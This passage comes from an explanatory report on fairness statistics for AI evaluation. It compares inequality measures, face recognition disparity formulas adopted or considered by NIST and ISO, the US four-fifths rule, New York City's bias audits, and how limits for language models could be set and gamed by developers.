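| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.59, 22.18, 22.86, 23.46 | 1.41 (1) | 0.013 (1) | 0.0039 (2) | 23.59 (6) |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 32.71, 30.35, 31.30, 32.67 | 2.36 (3) | 0.017 (2) | 0.0077 (5) | 32.71 (7) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 29.75, 35.78, 34.00, 29.36 | 6.42 (8) | 0.046 (3) | 0.0217 (8) | 35.78 (8) |

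Qwen2-VL-7B has the second-lowest error rate for its worst-served group but is the most unequal model by the Gini index on errors. Qwen2-VL-2B makes the most errors for its worst-served group and has the widest range, yet it comes third on the same index. All four statistics agree on the order of only 9 of the 28 pairs of models.

| Statistics | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Range and Gini index on successes | 0.86 |
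| Gini index on successes and highest group error | 0.62 |
| Range and Gini index on errors | 0.52 |
| Range and highest group error | 0.24 |
| Gini index on errors and Gini index on successes | 0.19 |
| Gini index on errors and highest group error | −0.62 |

The negative correlation in the last row means that picking models by the Gini index on errors would tend to favor those that make the most errors for their worst-served group. Öztürk and colleagues warn that inaccurate models can appear fair because they fail every group at a similarly high rate. Relative measures on errors make this more likely because they divide by the average error rate, which is large for inaccurate models. Counting successes instead of errors changes the sign of the correlation, although the group scores are the same.

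Lorenz curves show how much of this disagreement comes from the choice of index and how much from whether it is applied to errors or successes. The error curves cross in only 5 of the 28 pairs of models, and the success curves in 7. So in most pairs, once the evaluator has decided which to count, all relative indices that satisfy the transfer principle put the two models in the same order. But counting successes instead of errors reverses that order under every such index in 7 pairs. In 10 pairs, every such index gives the same order for both, and in the other 11, the error curves, the success curves or both cross.

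Ovis1.5 and FaceLLM are one of the seven reversed pairs. Ovis1.5 makes about seven times as many errors as FaceLLM, but its groups' error rates differ by a smaller percentage, so it is more equal on every relative index of errors. FaceLLM is more equal on every relative index of successes and on every absolute index.

The recomputed table is better evidence about the statistics than about the models, because the three smaller ethnic groups had only about 700 to 800 comparisons each. The standard error is roughly 0.8 points for FaceLLM's African group and 1.8 points for Ovis1.5's, so chance could account for several of the smaller ranges.

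Some rankings of current models do survive. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested how accurately two voice models answered spoken questions in four accents.

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| Range, points | 5.7 | 4.8 |
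| Gini index, failures | 0.125 | 0.123 |

Gemini is more accurate for every accent, and its curve is higher on successes and on absolute gaps. The curves for failures barely cross. The three best-served accents account for 68.10 percent of GPT's errors and 68.03 percent of Gemini's. A critic could therefore reverse the ranking by dividing the worst group's error rate by the average, which gives 1.276 for GPT and 1.279 for Gemini. The accuracy figures have margins of error of up to 1.1 points, so a difference this small is no reason to doubt that Gemini treats these accents at least as evenly as GPT.

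### What to publish

It is most useful to publish the full list of group scores, with the number of prompts behind each, so that readers can draw the curves and compute any statistic they prefer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports how far each model's accuracy with names from seven nationalities differs from its accuracy with abstract letters. The headline figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is the largest difference, 4.8 points. The full row shows that this difference is for Russian names, and that the other six are between 0 and 2.1 points. A model that scored 5 points higher with names of every nationality than with letters would have a slightly larger headline figure, even though it treated all seven nationalities alike.

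The list should include refusals. In the same study, one model's accuracy varied by about 21 points across nationalities, but by only about 6 points on the questions it answered. It refused 46 percent of questions with Indian names and 87 percent of those with Japanese names. Without the refusal rates, a reader would probably conclude that the model reasons much worse about some names.

The evaluator should then name the main statistic, explain the choice and give the formula. Han and colleagues' checklist includes the size of each group, the metric used to score the groups, whether the statistic uses raw scores, gaps or ratios, and the formula that combines them, with the reason for choosing it. The formula is needed because the same name can refer to different statistics. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), "MAD" means the average gap between pairs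 of groups, but many readers will expect the mean absolute deviation from the average. For Model A, the average gap between pairs is 0.080 and the mean absolute deviation is 0.064.

Finally, the evaluator should report which alternative statistics reverse the order. It is best to choose the alternatives before seeing the scores, since anyone who searches long enough can find a formula that reverses a close result. A reasonable set includes an absolute statistic, a relative one computed on both successes and failures, and the worst-group score. For Models A and B, the report could read: "We use the range because we want to limit how far any group falls behind the best-served one. By this measure, A is more unequal (0.20 against 0.18). The variance and the Gini index on success rates reverse the order because B serves two groups badly and A only one."

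With many models, a list of every reversal would be too long to read, so the evaluator can publish the rank correlation between the main statistic and each alternative, along with any change in which model comes first. Rampisela and colleagues treat two rankings as equivalent when Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is at least 0.9. With eight models and no ties, that allows only one reversed pair out of 28. That reversal still matters if it involves the top two models, because a buyer is choosing between them.

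## Fixing a statistic in a standard or a rule

A regulator who wants to limit disparities usually has to specify how much each statistic matters, because everyone who applies the rule has to reach the same verdict from the same scores. A researcher can instead publish several statistics and let readers weigh them. Two fields have already had to settle on formulas. Biometrics researchers have spent several years choosing summary measures for face recognition, and US agencies have screened hiring practices with a single ratio since 1978.

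### Three formulas for face recognition

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares that both show the same person if the score is above a threshold. A false match occurs when the system matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Each group therefore has two error rates, the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR).

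Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss institute, proposed combining the two ranges in the Fairness Discrepancy Rate:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=1-\Big[a\,(\max_k \mathrm{FMR}_k-\min_k \mathrm{FMR}_k)+(1-a)(\max_k \mathrm{FNMR}_k-\min_k \mathrm{FNMR}_k)\Big].$$

The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much false matches count. Scientists at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used ratios instead in the Inequity Rate:

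$$\mathrm{IR}=\left(\frac{\max_k \mathrm{FMR}_k}{\min_k \mathrm{FMR}_k}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{\max_k \mathrm{FNMR}_k}{\min_k \mathrm{FNMR}_k}\right)^{1-a}.$$

Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, audited both formulas and added a third, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability:

$$\mathrm{GARBE}=a\,G(\mathrm{FMR})+(1-a)\,G(\mathrm{FNMR}).$$

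Here $G$ is the Gini index multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, a correction for small numbers of groups. A system with equal error rates for all groups scores 1 on the FDR, 1 on the IR and 0 on the GARBE. A higher FDR means more equality, while a higher IR or GARBE means less.

### Testing the formulas on 126 algorithms

Howard and colleagues copied by hand the error rates NIST published in 2019 for 126 algorithms and eight groups defined by race and gender. They judged the formulas by three criteria: both kinds of error should contribute intuitively at normal weights, the scale should have recognisable reference points such as a minimum and a maximum, and the formula should still work when a group has no errors.

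| Criterion | FDR | IR | GARBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive contributions from both errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recognisable reference points | Yes | No | Yes |
| Works when a group has no errors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Values found with equal weights | Over 95% between 0.9 and 1 | 2.4 to 26.4 | 0.165 to 0.618 |

The FDR fails the first criterion because false matches are so rare. One algorithm had false non-match rates from 1.29 to 6.54 percent, but false match rates only from 0.001 to about 0.05 percent. With equal weights, its FDR is 0.9735. One group's false match rate is 50 times another's, but removing that disparity would raise the FDR only to 0.9738. The same algorithm's IR is about 16. Howard and colleagues found that the weight $a$ typically has to exceed 0.99 before false matches contribute as much to the FDR as false non-matches do.

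Whether this is a flaw depends on what the weight means. Setting $a$ to 0.99 makes a percentage point of false matches count 99 times as much as a percentage point of false non-matches, which is sensible if a user thinks a wrongful arrest is about a hundred times as bad as a missed identification. The FDR is misleading mainly when a user leaves $a$ at 0.5 and assumes this treats the two errors alike. The GARBE avoids the problem by measuring relative inequality, so it doesn't reflect how rare the errors are.

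A combined score for a language model would have the same problem. Suppose harmful answers make up 0.05 percent of one group's answers and 0.20 percent of another's, while refusals make up 4 and 8 percent. In an equally weighted sum of the two gaps, harmful answers contribute less than 4 percent of the total, although the second group gets them at four times the rate.

Howard and colleagues then used the GARBE to choose among algorithms. They discarded every algorithm for which another had both a lower overall false non-match rate and a lower GARBE, which left 9 of the 126. Of the more accurate algorithms that remained, one missed 0.22 percent of true matches and had a GARBE of 0.54, while another missed 0.38 percent and had a GARBE of 0.37. A buyer still has to decide whether the second algorithm's lower inequality is worth 1.6 more missed matches per thousand. Howard and colleagues did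 not repeat the selection with the FDR or the IR, so it is unclear how much the choice of formula would have changed the shortlist.

### What NIST and ISO adopted

NIST later moved away from dividing the highest rate by the lowest. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition*, explain that such ratios become unstable when error rates are very small. They list the alternatives that NIST considered, including adding a constant to the denominator and dividing the worst group's rate by the arithmetic or geometric mean of all the groups' rates.

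In a draft report of July 2022, NIST took Howard's three criteria, added two more and found no measure that suited its results perfectly, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Its leading candidate was the worst rate divided by the geometric mean:

$$M=\frac{\max_k e_k}{\left(\prod_k e_k\right)^{1/K}},$$

where $e_k$ is group $k$'s error rate. This depends much less on the best group. If the best of eight groups cuts its error rate to a tenth, the ratio of highest to lowest rises tenfold, but $M$ rises by only a third. It also satisfies the full transfer principle as long as no rate is zero, because moving two groups' rates closer together raises the geometric mean and can't raise the maximum.

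However, $M$ still rises when a group that is already well served improves. NIST wanted to avoid suggesting that an algorithm with almost no errors for one group and few for another is worse than one with more errors for both. No relative measure of errors can rule out this ranking, because relative measures are scale invariant and so don't reflect the overall level of errors.

NIST's published values of $M$ were almost all between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for false matches. A limit only makes sense for a particular statistic applied to a particular type of error, because under a single limit of 2, nearly every algorithm would pass on false non-matches and every algorithm would fail on false matches.

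NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, whose tables date from March 2025, still describes its summary measures as drafts and doesn't choose among them. For each algorithm, it lists the best and worst group rates, the Gini index, and the average distance of the group rates from their geometric mean on a logarithmic scale. It also divides the worst rate by the best rate, by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean. For false matches, it adds ratios that show which group has the higher rate, such as women's rate divided by men's.

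The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) also offers several statistics. For two groups, it offers the difference and the ratio. If false non-match rates are 10 and 20 percent, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. For more than two groups, it offers the worst rate relative to the geometric mean, and the Gini index. Measures that combine several disparities, such as the GARBE, appear only in an annex that sets no requirements. Vemury and Howard (2022) had already listed such measures as deprecated in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, while the standard was being drafted.

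The standard lets regulators and buyers decide how much disparity is acceptable, but it requires testers to write down the groups, the disparity measures and the size of difference that interests them before the test. It also advises against guessing a person's group from the photograph under test, because a distorted image could affect both the guess and the match. Inferring users' backgrounds from the wording of their prompts carries the same risk, since the wording also affects the model's answer. ISO now lists the standard as due for revision.

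### Zeros and upper limits

Evaluators of accurate systems can't assume that no error rate is zero or leave out the zeros, as income researchers usually can with incomes. Dividing by a geometric mean doesn't help, since a single zero makes the mean zero. Vemury and Howard's slides leave this problem unresolved.

| Statistic, computed on error rates | One group has no errors | No group has errors | Lowest and highest values |
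|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Defined | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Worst rate divided by best | Infinite | Undefined | 1 to infinity |
| Worst rate divided by geometric mean | Infinite | Undefined | 1 to infinity |
| Worst rate divided by arithmetic mean | Defined | Undefined | 1 to $K$ |
| Gini index | Defined | Undefined | 0 to $1-1/K$ |
| Gini index times $K/(K-1)$ | Defined | Undefined | 0 to 1 |

A rule that uses any statistic in the last five rows needs a separate clause for a system with no errors, presumably to count it as equal across groups.

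A statistic can be defined and still be uninformative. When Öztürk and colleagues set the threshold so that language models would falsely match 0.1 percent of pairs, both ratios were infinite across ethnic groups for all five models that could reach that setting. The Gini index stayed finite, but for two of the models it was 0.750, the maximum for four groups, even though the gap between the groups' rates was only about 0.1 percentage points. The three smaller groups had so few comparisons that, at that rate, the expected number of false matches in each was less than one, so a few errors that happened to fall in one group could push the index to its maximum.

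The upper limit also depends on which version of the Gini index the evaluator uses. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) includes the factor $K/(K-1)$ and attributes the formula to the ISO standard. Öztürk and colleagues leave the factor out. NIST describes its index as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, which, taken literally, is twice the usual figure.

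These differences can reverse a finding. At a false match rate of 1 percent, Qwen2-VL-7B has a Gini index of 0.182 across four ethnic groups and 0.151 across two genders, so it appears more unequal by ethnicity. With the correction, the figures become 0.243 and 0.302, and the model appears more unequal by gender. The correction gives the index the same maximum for any number of groups, but the corrected index no longer satisfies the replication principle.

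Dividing each group's error rate by a fixed benchmark would avoid both zero denominators and the dependence on other groups. If the rule says that no group's error rate may exceed 5 percent, an improvement for the best-served group can't make a model look worse. A measure that counts deviations below the benchmark as well as above it loses this advantage. Kotwal and Marcel describe one such measure, the average percentage deviation from a target false match rate, which is zero only when every group hits the target exactly. A group with a rate 50 percent below the target would count as much as a group with a rate 50 percent above it.

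### An index of disagreement

Neither NIST nor ISO chose a single measure, so it matters how often the candidates conflict. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) introduced an index of this disagreement. It averages how much the metrics differ in the scores and ranks they give each group, and 0 means perfect agreement. For two face recognition models, the index was between 0.99 and 1.14, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

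This is weak evidence of conflict. The groups were the initial letters of people's names, so the study says nothing about demographic disparities. The published figures for one threshold also show the metrics agreeing on the order of the groups:

| Group, by initial | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
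| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

If high accuracy and low error both count as good, the index for this table is 0.02. If the calculation ranks all three columns from low to high, accuracy appears to disagree with both error rates and the index is 0.91. Alsayed's formula has no step that reverses accuracy, so the direction of the scales may account for much of the reported disagreement. The published results can't confirm this, because they report the index for lower thresholds than the table uses.

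### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has had a numerical limit for much longer. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, an evaluator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result, known as the impact ratio, is below 0.80, the agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact. The employer may then have to show that the selection procedure is related to the job, but the finding doesn't by itself make the procedure illegal.

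The impact ratio of the lowest group is the inverse of the ratio of highest to lowest, so it has the properties of a relative measure, including the lack of mirror consistency. For example, suppose one employer selects 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, and a second employer selects 90 and 75 percent. The first employer has the larger disparity when the ratio is computed from selection rates (0.50 against 0.83), but the second has the larger disparity when it is computed from rejection rates (0.99 against 0.40).

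| | 2% against 1% | 90% against 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.50, fails | 0.83, passes |
| Ratio of rejection rates, lower to higher | 0.99, passes | 0.40, fails |
| Difference | 1 point | 15 points |
| Difference in standard errors, with 500 applicants per group | 1.3, not significant | 6.2, significant |

The first employer fails, although equal treatment would give the worse-off group only one more job per hundred applicants. The second passes, although equal treatment would give the worse-off group 15 more. Comparing rejection rates would reverse both results. Because the guidelines always compare selection rates, the rule is stricter for competitive jobs than for jobs that most applicants get.

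The rule compares rates among everyone who applies, regardless of qualifications. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* notes that such comparisons reflect an assumption that resources should go to groups in proportion to their size. The guidelines address qualifications at the next step, when the employer defends the procedure.

### The conflict with significance tests

American courts also ask whether a difference could be due to chance. In two 1977 cases, *Castaneda v. Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Supreme Court treated differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. The last row of the table shows that this test can contradict the four-fifths rule in either direction, even with the same number of applicants.

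The tests conflict because they measure different things. The four-fifths rule measures the size of a disparity, regardless of the number of applicants. If two groups of 100 both have a true selection rate of 10 percent, chance alone pushes the ratio of the lower observed rate to the higher one below 0.80 about 59 percent of the time. A significance test accounts for chance, but with enough data it flags differences too small to matter. Rates of 50 and 49 percent differ significantly once each group has about 19,200 applicants.

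Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. This flexibility helps an investigator but makes the rule's outcome less predictable.

This conflict is greater for language models because the evaluator decides how many prompts to run. An employer can't easily invite another 10,000 applicants, whereas Gao and colleagues ran enough pairs per model in their hiring audit to detect a gap of 0.61 percentage points. If a rule prohibited every statistically significant gap, a developer could pass by running a small test, and a critic could make almost any model fail by running a very large one.

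### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies the impact ratio to software. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although someone considering a lawsuit might find the figure useful.

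Many tools produce scores instead of selections. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This gives every auditor the same cut-off, but the employer may use a different one. In the earlier example of eight applicants, group X has four scores of 70, and group Y has two of 90 and two of 50. The median is 70, so nobody in group X scores above it, while half of group Y does. Group X's impact ratio is therefore 0, even though an employer who interviews the top six would interview all of group X and only half of group Y.

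Auditors may exclude a group from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but they must explain why and still publish the group's size and rate.

### The legal position

The four-fifths rule has lost much of its federal backing. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the agencies that issued the guidelines, told its staff to close pending complaints that alleged only disparate impact.

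An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue, and state and city laws such as New York's can still apply. The guidelines are easier to withdraw than a statute, so an evaluator who wants to cite the 0.80 limit as law would need to check their current status. The limit's justification as a statistical convention is no stronger than it was in 1978.

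### Setting a limit for a language model

The 0.80 limit doesn't work well for accuracy. If every group's success rate is at least 0.80, the lowest rate can't be less than four-fifths of the highest, so a reasonably accurate model always passes. Model D's ratio is 0.96, even though its highest failure rate is five times its lowest. The same limit would be too strict for most strong models if it were applied to failure rates, since error rates of 1.0 and 1.3 percent would fail. A rule also has to specify rounding, because Model B's success ratio of 0.798 fails but would pass if rounded to two decimal places.

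A limit on the difference is easier to explain to the people it protects. "No group may get more than 5 extra wrong answers per hundred requests" describes something a user could notice. Models A and B exceed this limit, while C and D meet it. C meets it by performing badly for every group, so the rule also needs a minimum score for each group.

The rule then has to assign the burden of proof. If a model passes unless a test finds a significant gap above 5 points, small tests favour the developer. Requiring the test to show that the gap is below 5 points gives the developer a reason to collect more data. Under this stricter rule, the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval for the gap must be below 5 points. If two groups chosen in advance each have a true success rate of 90 percent, the model has an 80 percent chance of passing with about 450 unpaired prompts per group.

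Anyone who has to meet a limit will also look for easier ways to do so than serving people better, such as redrawing the groups. Howard and colleagues warn that error counts of 5, 5 and 10 give a corrected Gini index of 0.25, but that merging the first two groups produces counts of 10 and 10 and an index of 0. This merger lowers the index only because the numbers are counts. If they are error rates for equally large groups, it leaves rates of 5 and 10 and raises the corrected index to 0.33. With rates, merging the worst-served group with a better-served one hides disparity. In this example, it leaves rates of 5 and 7.5 and lowers the index to 0.20.

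A developer can also choose which comparison to publicise. Biometric Update reports that the company Corsight announced equal false match rates for men and women in the Black and white test groups. In NIST's wider comparison, Corsight's false match rate for its worst group was 20.63 times the geometric mean.

Another way is to test the system in a different form from the one people use. Many face recognition studies give each group the threshold that suits it best, although real systems normally apply one threshold to everyone. For Ovis1.5, a model Öztürk and colleagues tested, the four ethnic groups' error rates differ by 2.4 points when each group has its own threshold. With a shared threshold, their false match rates differ by 14.3 points. Linghu and colleagues strongly discourage separate thresholds and note that most studies still use them, despite the ISO standard. The equivalent for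 a language model would be to test each dialect or language with a system prompt tuned for it, but release the model with a single prompt for everyone.

A developer can also raise the impact ratio by moving the real decision to a later step. If a screening tool selects 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, the ratio is 0.50. If the developer lowers the cut-off so that the tool passes 90 and 80 percent, the ratio rises to 0.89, but a recruiter or a second model then has to reject most of these applicants, and the disparity may reappear there. In a related case, *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory earlier step. A rule for language models would need to cover both the model's output and the final decision.
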